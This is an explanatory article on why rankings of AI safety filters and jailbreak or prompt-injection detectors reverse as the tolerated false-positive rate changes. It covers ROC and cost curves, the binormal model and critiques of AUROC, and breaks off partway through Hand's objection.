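# Why safety rankings of AI systems flip when the tolerated error rate changes

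## What a safety ranking compares, and where the tolerated error rate enters

A safety ranking orders AI systems by how well they avoid a stated kind of harm. The systems may be language models or safety filters, which are smaller programs that block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. Every system makes more than one kind of mistake, and an operator can usually reduce one kind by accepting more of another. The order can therefore depend on the tolerated error rate.

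Suppose two filters, A and B, screen the requests that people send to a chatbot. If the operator lets each filter wrongly block 10% of harmless requests, A catches 95% of the harmful ones and B catches 85%. If the operator allows only 0.1%, A catches 20% and B catches 60%, so B now ranks above A.

The tolerated error rate is the highest rate of a stated kind of error that a user, laboratory or regulator will accept. A different tolerated rate can reverse the safety ranking of two filters, even when the filters and the test stay the same. At a tolerated rate of 10%, filter A is safer because it misses 5 harmful requests in 100, while filter B misses 15. At 0.1%, B is safer by a wide margin.

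### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A filter can work at both settings because it computes a score for each request, with a higher score meaning "more likely harmful", and flags every request whose score is above a cutoff, called the threshold. EPFL's teaching page *Evaluating a classifier* describes the threshold as a choice made after the model and all its scores are fixed. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more requests, both harmful and harmless.

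A filter's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless items it flags. The pair of rates at one threshold is the filter's operating point. Filter A has one operating point at an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 95%, and another at an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 20%.

The comparison uses two rates rather than a simpler single figure for accuracy because harmful items are usually rare. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, an older machine-learning paper that sets out most of the logic needed here, considers a population where ordinary cases outnumber the interesting ones by 999 to 1. A rule that labels everything ordinary is then 99.9% accurate, but it would be worthless as a safety filter because it would catch nothing harmful.

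The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A filter that scored requests at random would follow the diagonal between these corners. A perfect filter would reach the top left corner, where it flags all of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. One operating point is clearly better than another if it lies directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to the left. If it lies above and to the *right*, it catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and the plot alone is not enough to determine which point is preferable.

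The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If you double every score and the threshold, the filter flags the same requests. It therefore makes little sense to compare two filters at the same threshold, such as 0.8, because a score of 0.8 may be rare for one and common for the other. The usual approach is to fix the FPR, set each filter's threshold to meet it, and compare the TPRs. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion.

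The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but unhelpful to someone who has to run a model at a particular threshold.

The practical effect of the error rates also depends on the base rate, which is the share of items in real use that are harmful. If the chatbot receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, the base rate is 0.1%.

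| Tolerated FPR | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests caught by A | Harmful requests caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 950 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 200 | 600 |

At the looser setting, A stops 100 more harmful requests a day than B, but each filter also turns away almost 100,000 people who did nothing wrong. Many operators could not accept that, so A's lead at 10% is of no use to them.

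### Systems that may decline to answer

A threshold can also govern when a model speaks. Many question-answering systems attach a confidence score to each answer and decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when the confidence is too low. The technical name is selective prediction. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the standard definitions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers:

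- coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked
- selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the confidence scores are informative, it lowers selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, on which lower is better. Here too, only the order of the scores matters. Luo and colleagues point out that a model can attach badly wrong percentages to its answers and still choose perfectly which questions to decline, as long as it scores every right answer above every wrong one.

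Two more invented systems, Assistant C and Assistant D, are given the same 1,000 questions. When each answers the 900 it is most confident about, C gets 90 wrong and D gets 108, so their selective risks are 10% and 12%. When each answers only its top 300, C gets 15 wrong (5%) and D gets 3 (1%). C is therefore the better choice for a company that needs nine in ten questions answered by machine, while D is better for a hospital that wants hardly any wrong answers from the machine and has doctors to handle the questions it leaves unanswered.

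There are two ways to compare systems on such a curve. One is to fix the coverage and compare the risks, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for scientific questions at coverages of 80% and 90%. The other is to fix the risk and compare the coverages. The fixed risk is the tolerated error rate, the highest share of wrong answers the user will accept, and the better system is the one that can answer more questions without exceeding it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls finding the threshold that lets a system answer the most questions within that limit "the central calibration problem".

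### One attempt and many

Repeating requests changes rankings even without a threshold. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe response on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Each request therefore has a probability of success or failure per attempt, and the relevant figure depends on the number of attempts, k.

Researchers use several measures, depending on what counts as the outcome. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits work where one good result is enough, such as searching for a proof that a computer can check. It also suits measuring a dangerous ability, since a malicious user can keep trying. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that *all* k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks, and it suits work that has to go right every time. The any-failure rate at k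 is the chance that at least one of k responses to a query is unsafe, averaged over queries.

Because the any-failure rate is averaged over queries, the ranking of two models can flip when the number of responses per query changes. For example, two models might be tested on 100 queries. The even model has a 1% chance of an unsafe response on every query. The patchy model has a 60% chance on two of the queries and never fails on the other 98. With one response per query, the even model is slightly safer, with an any-failure rate of 1% against 1.2%. With 100 independent responses per query, the even model produces at least one unsafe response on about 63% of queries. The patchy model's rate rises only to 2%, because it can fail on only two queries.

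A single-response test would have ranked the even model first. For a product that millions of people use every day, with the same questions coming up again and again, that could easily be the wrong choice. (If the two bad queries are the catastrophic ones, it could be the right choice after all. An any-failure rate counts failures and does not weigh them.)

### When the order can reverse, and when it cannot

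For filters, cautious assistants and repeated attempts alike, each system has a performance curve that plots the quantity people compare against the one they fix, such as the FPR, the coverage or the number of attempts. A ranking compares the curves at a single value of the fixed quantity. If two systems' order reverses between one value and another, their curves must cross somewhere in between.

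Suppose the curves for Filters A and B meet only once between the two settings above, at an FPR of 3%, where both filters catch 80% of harmful requests. This is the crossing point, and the order reverses only when the limit on false alarms passes it. Moving the limit from 10% to 5% leaves A ahead, and moving it from 1% to 0.1% leaves B ahead.

In an example from Provost and Fawcett, two systems each rank 100 cases, half of them positive (here, harmful). One system recognises a feature that occurs in 20 of the positive cases and in no negative ones. It puts those 20 at the top of its list and orders the other 80 at random. The other system recognises a feature that occurs in 20 of the negative cases and in no positive ones. It puts those 20 at the bottom and orders the rest at random.

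Suppose a team of human reviewers reads down the list. If the team has time for 20 cases, the system that spots positives gives it 20 harmful ones, and the system that spots negatives gives it 12.5 on average. If the team has time for 80, the figures are 42.5 and 50. The two systems are tied at 50 cases, with 31.25 each. Both have an AUROC of 0.7, but which one finds more harmful cases depends on how far down the list the team gets.

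Sometimes the curves do not cross. If one system is at least as good as another at every operating point, it dominates, and no tolerated error rate can reverse their order. Only then can we say "A is safer than B" without specifying the error rate. Provost and Fawcett take the strict view that one classifier can be called better than another only if it dominates over the whole space.

Dominance at every false-alarm rate is a stricter requirement than operators need in practice. If an operator will never accept more than 1% false alarms, and B is ahead of A at every rate up to 1%, then B is the better filter for that operator, even if A is ahead at 10%. But someone has to state the range first, and the claim holds only within it. Dominance also depends on the test items. If the same filters are tested on another kind of harmful request, both curves may move, perhaps enough to cross.

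Where neither system dominates, an operator can also keep both. Provost and Fawcett prove that a suitable combination of classifiers does at least as well as the best of them at any limit on false alarms. The operator then doesn't have to commit to one filter permanently, but still has to choose a limit.

### Three tolerances that share a name

"We tolerate a 1% error rate" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse because each is a percentage of cases in which something goes wrong.

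| What the user limits | Counted out of | What the user then compares | An empty way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (FPR) | Harmless items | Share of harmful items caught | Flag nothing |
| Errors among answers given (selective risk) | Questions answered | Share of questions answered | Answer almost nothing |
| Failures over repeated use (any-failure rate at k) | Queries, each asked k times | Useful work done within the limit | Refuse everything |

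The last column shows why a tolerance cannot rank systems by itself. A filter that never flags anything raises no false alarms, so it meets any limit on them, and the user has to measure something else as well.

A stricter limit can also make a system more or less cautious, depending on which error it restricts. Tightening a limit on wrong answers or unsafe responses reduces the harm itself and makes the system more cautious, whereas tightening a limit on false alarms reduces nuisance but makes a given filter let more harmful requests through. Someone who demands "a very low error rate" from a safety filter, and gets a very low FPR, may have asked for a less protective filter without noticing.

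If each response has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 100 independent responses is 63%. To hold that chance to 1%, the rate per response has to be about 1 in 10,000. So if a regulator sets a 1% limit without stating the number of uses, the required rate per response can differ a hundredfold, depending on whether the limit covers one response or 100.

A ranking on one of these measures may not hold on the others. One filter can catch more harmful requests than another at every FPR when each request is sent once, yet do worse when people send the same request fifty times. This can happen if the first filter has a small chance of missing any request, while the second filter's misses are concentrated on a few requests.

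### Capability thresholds are something else

In the safety policies of AI companies, "threshold" usually means a level of model ability rather than a cutoff on the score of a single request. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "capability thresholds", called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve company policies then in existence used thresholds of this kind.

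In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, one of the highest such thresholds. According to OpenAI, a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them, without step-by-step human direction. When a model reaches this level, the company must put stronger safeguards in place.

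Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that passes a certain level of ability requires stricter safeguards. To meet one such set of safeguards, the company built classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. The capability threshold determines whether a model needs classifiers of that standard, and the classifiers' own threshold then determines which requests they block, including how many harmless ones.

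Developers can misjudge whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models were clearly close to a level, but no test could settle whether they had passed it, and the company applied the safeguards anyway. Google adds a margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Lowering an alert threshold triggers the closer assessment earlier but doesn't change how many of a chatbot's users a filter turns away.

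## Detectors: why ROC curves cross

A detector here is any program that scores items for harm, including the filters described above. Two detectors can be about equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones and still have ROC curves that cross, usually because their scores scatter by different amounts. One detector may give nearly all harmful items a moderately high score, while another gives some of them an extremely high score and the rest scores similar to those of harmless items. The second does better when the operator tolerates very few false alarms, and the first does better when the operator tolerates many.

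### The binormal model

The standard approach is the binormal model, which assumes that scores for harmless items follow one normal distribution (a bell curve) and scores for harmful items follow another. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, describe it as by far the most frequently used model of its kind.

Let the harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation (spread) σ₀, and the harmful scores mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to the corresponding x. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 because 1% of the curve lies below −2.33. The ROC curve then follows in four steps.

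1. At a threshold t, the share of harmless items that score above t is FPR = Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀).
2. Solving for the threshold gives t = μ₀ − σ₀·Φ⁻¹(FPR).
3. The share of harmful items above the same threshold is TPR = Φ((μ₁ − t)/σ₁).
4. Substituting the threshold from step 2 gives TPR = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR)), where a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁.

a is the gap between the two mean scores divided by the spread of the harmful scores, and b is the spread of the harmless scores divided by the spread of the harmful ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)).

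Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the formula in step 4 turns the curve into a straight line, Φ⁻¹(TPR) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR), with slope b. Two lines with the same slope never meet, so if two detectors have the same b, the one with the larger a dominates. Two lines with different slopes meet exactly once, at

Φ⁻¹(FPR) = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂).

Under this model, *any* difference in b makes the curves cross somewhere, but often at an FPR where nobody would run a filter. For example, the curve for a detector with a = 3 and b = 1 crosses the curve for one with a = 1 and b = 0.8 at an FPR of about one in 10²³. For the curves to cross at an FPR between 0.1% and 10%, the detector with the larger b must also have the larger a, and the difference in a must be between about 1.3 and 3.1 times the difference in b.

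### Detectors A and B

In an invented example, detector A has a = 2.1 and b = 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.931. Detector B has a = 1.6 and b = 0.5, which gives 0.924, so A is slightly better by that measure. By the formula, their ROC curves cross at Φ⁻¹(FPR) = (1.6 − 2.1)/(1 − 0.5) = −1, which is an FPR of 15.9%.

| Tolerated FPR | Harmful items A catches | Harmful items B catches |
|---|---|---|
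| 30% | 94% | 91% |
| 15.9% | 86% | 86% |
| 5% | 68% | 78% |
| 1% | 41% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 52% |

We can rescale both detectors' scores so that harmless examples average 0 with a spread of 1. On this scale, harmful examples average 2.1 with a spread of 1 for detector A, and 3.2 with a spread of 2 for detector B.

Half of the harmful items score above 3.2 on B, but fewer than one in a thousand harmless items do, so an operator can set a very high threshold and still catch that half. On A, half of the harmful items score above 2.1, but so do about 18 in a thousand harmless items. If the operator allows only one false alarm per thousand harmless items, A's threshold has to rise to about 3.1, and A then misses most of the harmful items.

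B's wide spread also leaves about 5.5% of harmful items with scores below the average harmless score, compared with 1.8% for A. To catch those items with B, the operator would have to flag more than half of all harmless traffic. A has fewer such items, so it catches more harmful items than B when the limit on false alarms is loose.

AUROC ranks A first because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those that no operator would accept. This averaging amounts to an assumption about how much each kind of error matters. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) states that the test with the larger area is better as long as the curves do not cross, a condition that people tend to leave out.

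The bell curves are a simplification. Gneiting and Vogel note that a binormal ROC curve bends the same way along its whole length only if b = 1. B's curve has a small hook near the top right corner, where it dips below the diagonal because the very lowest scores belong more often to harmful items than to harmless ones. This happens only at FPRs above 99.9%, so it doesn't matter in practice. The crossing doesn't depend on the hook or on bell curves. Provost and Fawcett's two systems, one that spots positives and one that spots negatives, have ROC curves that cross without either. A bigger worry is that at an FPR of 0.1% the result depends on the few highest-scoring harmless items, and real scores need not follow a bell curve that far out.

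### Prompt-injection detectors

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) make a similar comparison of real detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model abandon its operator's instructions. The simplest detector weighs the words and word pairs in a prompt. Others use a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning, or use RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small language models that the researchers retrained as classifiers. Several hybrids combine these methods with each other or with hand-written rules about suspicious phrasing.

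The researchers trained on 694 public prompts, chose thresholds on 149 more and tested on another 149 from the same sources. They did this three times with different random divisions of the data. On this in-distribution test, DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and RoBERTa caught 55.1%. At 5% RoBERTa was slightly ahead, with 95.7% against 94.5%. RoBERTa also led on macro-F1, by 0.954 to 0.935. (Macro-F1 rates a detector at a single threshold, combining how many items of each class it finds with how often its labels are right, and gives both classes equal weight.)

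This apparent reversal is uncertain because only 40 of the 149 test prompts were harmless. One false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, so the test cannot measure an FPR of 1%, and the figures at "1%" depend on one or two high-scoring harmless prompts in each division. A detector with a true FPR of 5% would raise no false alarms on 40 prompts about one time in eight. Across the three divisions, the results had standard deviations of 10 to 12 percentage points at 1% FPR. At 5% FPR, the two models differed by about one point, with standard deviations of five to seven points.

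Akinrele and Gowda also tested the detectors on three larger sets from sources they had kept out of training. The broad set mixes harmful requests with everyday instructions. The hard-negative set pairs injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, and the standard set is a public prompt-injection benchmark.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | DeBERTa at 1% FPR | RoBERTa at 1% FPR | DeBERTa at 5% FPR | RoBERTa at 5% FPR |
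|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 40 | 74% | 55% | 94% | 96% |
| Broad | 384 | 34% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Hard-negative | 339 | 35% | 11% | 60% | 35% |
| Standard | 1,993 | 10% | 10% | 29% | 31% |

The reversal between 1% and 5% FPR does not recur on any of the larger sets. RoBERTa leads at both rates on the broad set, DeBERTa leads at both on the hard-negative set, and the two are nearly tied on the standard set. The ranking of this pair therefore depends more on the test set than on the FPR.

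A different pair of detectors gives better evidence of crossing. One of the hybrids scores prompts by meaning and hands the uncertain ones to a second detector. On the broad set, it caught 50% of attacks at an FPR of 10%, while the simple word-weighing detector caught 40%. The hybrid also had a much higher AUROC, 0.784 against 0.673. But at an FPR of 1%, the hybrid caught no attacks in any of the three runs, while the word-weighing detector caught 11% on average. Every threshold that let the hybrid flag an attack also made it flag more than 1% of the harmless prompts. This can happen when many attacks and harmless prompts share the top score.

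Both gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. That variation understates the uncertainty, though, because all three runs used the same 384 harmless prompts, and 1% of 384 is fewer than four prompts.

Some of the study's other reversals are weaker evidence of crossing curves than they seem. On the standard set, a hybrid of meaning and rules had the best macro-F1, 0.730, while a hybrid of RoBERTa and rules scored 0.637. At an FPR of 1%, the RoBERTa hybrid caught 12% of attacks and the other hybrid caught 6%. But the researchers computed macro-F1 at a threshold fixed on the original data, and a good detector can get a poor macro-F1 simply because its threshold doesn't suit the new data. The RoBERTa hybrid was ahead at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% and on AUROC, so these figures give no sign that the two ROC curves cross.

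Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains much of the weakness at strict limits. They suggest temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's confidence scores by a constant factor. This could make the scores easier to read as probabilities, but it can't raise the TPR at a given FPR. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and catching more attacks at a 1% FPR requires a detector that orders them differently.

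### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Four use signals from inside the chat model as it processes a prompt. The fifth measures perplexity, which is how improbable the prompt's wording is to a language model. The researchers set thresholds using real users' harmless prompts, checked false alarms on 500 other such prompts, and averaged detection rates over twelve families of jailbreak.

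Several pairs of detectors changed order. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. The linear probe is simpler. It computes a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations, and the researchers trained it on 1,600 labelled examples.

| Chat model | Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
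| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 61% | 16% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 51% | 29% |
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57% | 13% |
| Llama-2 | Perplexity | 0.574 | 25% | 17% |

The binormal model describes the Llama-3 pair well. Calculating a and b from each detector's AUROC and its catch at a 1% FPR gives about 4.5 and 2.4 for MTK, and 2.2 and 1.05 for the probe. The resulting curves cross at an FPR of roughly 4%. At 5%, they predict catches of 75% for MTK and 69% for the probe, close to the 74% and 68% that Tehabsim and colleagues measured. The fit is rough because it treats the nominal FPRs as exact. MTK's large b means that its harmful scores vary much less than its harmless scores, a pattern that does badly at strict limits.

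The perplexity detector is an extreme case of the opposite pattern. Its AUROC on Llama-2 is barely better than guessing because it can't reliably distinguish fluent jailbreaks from ordinary text. But one family of attacks contains such odd strings of characters that the detector caught every attack in it at an FPR of 1%. Those detections, together with some from other families, put it ahead of MTK at the strict limit.

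Tehabsim and colleagues label these results "Not a ranking of detectors" because they had to adapt two of the five detectors, though not MTK or the linear probe, to some of the chat models. MTK's results also depend on a random seed. On Llama-3, the seed in its public release gave the best average AUROC of the 50 or so that the researchers tried, so MTK's lead on that measure may be partly luck. At the 1% setting on Llama-3, MTK raised three false alarms on the 500 harmless prompts and the probe raised two. That difference is too small to explain the probe's advantage at 1%, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

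On Vicuna, another of the chat models, the detector HiddenDetect had a higher AUROC than MTK (0.930 against 0.912), but MTK caught more at a nominal 1% FPR (37% against 27%). That second comparison was uneven, because MTK's actual FPR was 2.0% and HiddenDetect's was 0.6%. On Llama-2, the linear probe ranked first on AUROC and at both 5% and 1% FPR, so the winner stayed the same.

The study also shows that estimates based on bell curves can be far off. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. If the harmless and harmful scores had followed bell curves of equal spread, MTK would have caught about 72% of these attacks at an FPR of 5%, but it caught 11%. When the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the share caught jumped to 100%, because almost all of these attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold for the 5.4% FPR.

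An operator's actual FPR can also fall on the other side of a crossing point from the planned one without the operator knowing it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on curated instructions, its FPR on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. An operator choosing between the invented detectors A and B would pick B for a planned FPR of 5%, but if the actual FPR turned out to be 27%, A would have been the better choice.

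### When the order stays the same

Reversals are not universal. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested four published safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Their order was the same on both measures:

| Classifier | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
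| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

On this test, the detector with the highest AUROC of the four was the right choice. The choice mattered more than someone might conclude from the AUROCs, which are all above 0.93. At an FPR of 1%, WildGuard missed less than 0.5% of harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma missed about 70%.

Llorente-Saguer also compared three ways of training probes on the internal activations of twelve small models. On average, the three again ranked in the same order by AUROC and by catch rate at 1% FPR. Two probes swapped places on a few models, but their AUROCs differed by only about 0.001 and the error ranges for their catch rates at 1% FPR overlapped, so the swaps could easily be noise.

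The prompts in this test were plain requests in English, without jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve kinds of jailbreak, and their detectors were often excellent on one kind and useless on another. That unevenness spreads out the scores of harmful prompts more for some detectors than for others, and in the binormal model this difference in spread makes the curves cross. This could plausibly explain why one study found reversals and the other didn't, though neither tested it directly.

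### A reporting standard from privacy research

Privacy researchers ran into the same problem some years earlier with membership inference attacks. Such an attack takes a trained model and a record, such as a patient's file, and guesses whether the record was in the model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that published attacks looked good partly because papers did not report how often the attacks raised false alarms.

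*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. The first is a serious breach of privacy for a few people, while the second is practically useless.

Existing attacks showed the same kind of reversal. One with 59.5% accuracy identified nobody at an FPR of 0.1%, while another with only 53.5% accuracy did better at low FPRs. Carlini and colleagues recommended that researchers report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plot the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary plot, the range of FPRs below 1% takes up only the leftmost hundredth. Logarithmic axes give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as 1% to 10%.

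Researchers have since proposed the same practice for AI safety. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting low-FPR figures alongside AUROC by default, using the lowest FPR that the harmless test data can support. Tehabsim and colleagues also ask for the TPR on each family of attacks and the FPR that the detector actually reaches on realistic traffic.

There is a strong case for reporting a safety filter's detection rate at a low false positive rate (FPR), but the reason differs from the one in privacy research. A privacy attack succeeds even if it exposes only one person in a thousand, but a filter that stops so few attacks has failed. Filters need low FPRs because harmful requests are rare. If a filter only sends suspicious requests to a slower second check, its operator may accept an FPR of 5% or 10%, and comparing filters at 0.1% could lead the operator to choose the wrong one. The low-FPR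 end of the ROC curve is therefore more useful than a single figure at an FPR somebody else picked.

The practice is still not universal. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a toxicity classifier when the language model underneath it changes slightly. The paper relied mainly on AUROC, which fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.5, the level of guessing. Almost any measure would show a collapse that large. The effects of smaller changes are harder to judge. The paper calls them minimal because AUROC dropped by less than 5%.

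A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection at a strict FPR limit. Llorente-Saguer trained a probe on the base version of Google's Gemma-3 model and then applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. Its AUROC was 0.922, which is 0.057 below that of a probe trained directly on the instruction-following version. At an FPR of 1%, the transferred probe caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the directly trained probe.

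## Single summary scores and the costs they assume

A developer who doesn't know which false-alarm rate an operator will accept can report AUROC, which needs no threshold. But a summary score like AUROC still involves a choice of operating points, because it averages over many of them with weights that are easy to overlook.

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. FPRs below 1% therefore get 1% of the weight, while FPRs above 50%, where a filter would block most harmless requests, get half. This is why detector A has a slightly higher AUROC than detector B, even though B has the higher average if the range stops at any FPR below about 60%.

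The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same problem. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes it as a system's expected quality when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A company that needs nine in ten questions answered, and uses this area to choose a system, would be comparing systems mostly on their performance at coverages it will never use.

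One fix is to average the TPR over only the FPRs an operator might accept, which gives the partial AUROC. For FPRs up to 1%, A's average TPR is about 30% and B's is about 60%. This shows B's advantage, but someone has to choose the range, and every FPR within it still counts equally. The average over a narrow range also depends on very few harmless test items. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that attempts to restrict the area have not produced a measure with a clear meaning for decisions. A range of FPRs doesn't account for how common harmful items are or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

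### The expected cost of an operating point

Both can go into one formula:

expected cost per item = base rate × cost of a miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × FPR

The first term is the cost of the harmful items that get through, and the second is the cost of the harmless items that the detector flags. Moving to a looser threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. The move breaks even when

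base rate × cost of a miss × (rise in TPR) = (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × (rise in FPR).

Rearranging this gives the slope of an equal-cost line on the ROC plot:

slope = (rise in TPR) ÷ (rise in FPR) = [(1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [base rate × cost of a miss]

All operating points on such a line have the same cost, and lines further up and to the left have lower costs. A detector's best operating point is where its ROC curve touches the lowest-cost line it can reach. Steep lines touch the curve near the left edge, where the detector flags little, and shallow lines touch it further right. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much, the slope is 1/5.

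The next table applies the formula to detectors A and B, each at its own best threshold. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Setting | Slope | Detector | Best FPR | TPR there | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, a miss costs 100 | 10 | A | 1.6% | 48% | 0.068 |
| | | B | 0.7% | 64% | 0.043 |
| 1 item in 10 is harmful, a miss costs 50 | 0.18 | A | 41% | 97% | 0.52 |
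| | | B | 39% | 93% | 0.71 |

B has the lower cost in the first setting and A in the second. This is true even though a miss costs less in the second setting, because harmful items are so much more common there that catching nearly all of them justifies many false alarms. The base rate and the cost ratio affect the choice only through the slope, so neither determines it alone. A has the lower cost once a miss costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm if 1 item in 10 is harmful, or about 1,560 times as much if 1 in 1,000 is.

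An operator can also use the best FPR to check the assumed costs. If blocking 41% of harmless requests seems absurd, the operator doesn't really believe all three assumptions behind that figure: that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that a tenth of requests are harmful, and that blocking is the right response to a flag. Perhaps a false alarm is worse than the operator first thought. Or perhaps a flag should only trigger a second check, so that a false alarm would do little enough harm for the high FPR to make sense.

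Accuracy, the share of items a detector labels correctly, is the special case in which both kinds of error count equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not about health care, accuracy was the most common measure in papers on two-class problems, and more than half of those papers reported it.

The formula assigns every miss the same cost and adds up the costs. An operator who cares much more about some harms than others needs a separate cost and base rate for each. The cost of a miss is hard to estimate, but the operator implicitly sets one by picking a threshold.

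### When the costs are uncertain

Provost and Fawcett's convex hull shows which detectors are worth keeping before the error costs are settled. If all the ROC curves are drawn on one plot, the hull is the line a string would follow if it were stretched tightly over the top of them from the bottom left corner to the top right. A detector can have the lowest expected cost under some set of error costs only if its curve touches the hull, so any detector whose curve never touches it can be discarded.

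For A and B, the string follows B's curve up to an FPR of about 11%, runs straight to A's curve at about 20%, and follows A's curve from there. The crossing point at 15.9% lies just below the straight stretch, so no combination of costs and base rate makes it the best setting for either detector. An operator with a hard FPR limit of 15.9% could catch 87% of harmful items instead of 86% by setting B to 11% and A to 20% and sending each item to one of them at random.

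The hull doesn't directly show how much money or harm is at stake in choosing between two detectors. It is also computed from test data, so some of its points may be where they are by chance.

Drummond and Holte's cost curves, which they set out in 2006, make the size of the difference visible. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, explain the construction. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio in one number between 0 and 1:

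x = (base rate × cost of a miss) ÷ [base rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm]

The vertical axis shows the expected cost divided by the same denominator. Each operating point then becomes a straight line from the FPR on the left edge to the miss rate (1 − TPR) on the right edge. The cost curve is the lower boundary of a detector's lines, and a lower curve is better.

B's cost curve is lower up to x = 0.61, and A's is lower beyond that. The first setting in the table is at x = 0.09 and the second at x = 0.85. The same plot can show the costs of flagging nothing and of flagging everything, so a reader can see where a detector is worth running. In the first setting, flagging nothing costs 0.1 per item, not much more than A's 0.068.

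Flach and colleagues point out that a cost curve is optimistic because it assumes the best possible threshold at every value of x. Operators have to estimate that threshold from old data, and it may not suit new traffic.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUROC has a deeper fault than averaging over irrelevant FPRs, which is that it in effect assumes different costs for different classifiers.

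1. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that only their ratio matters. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1.
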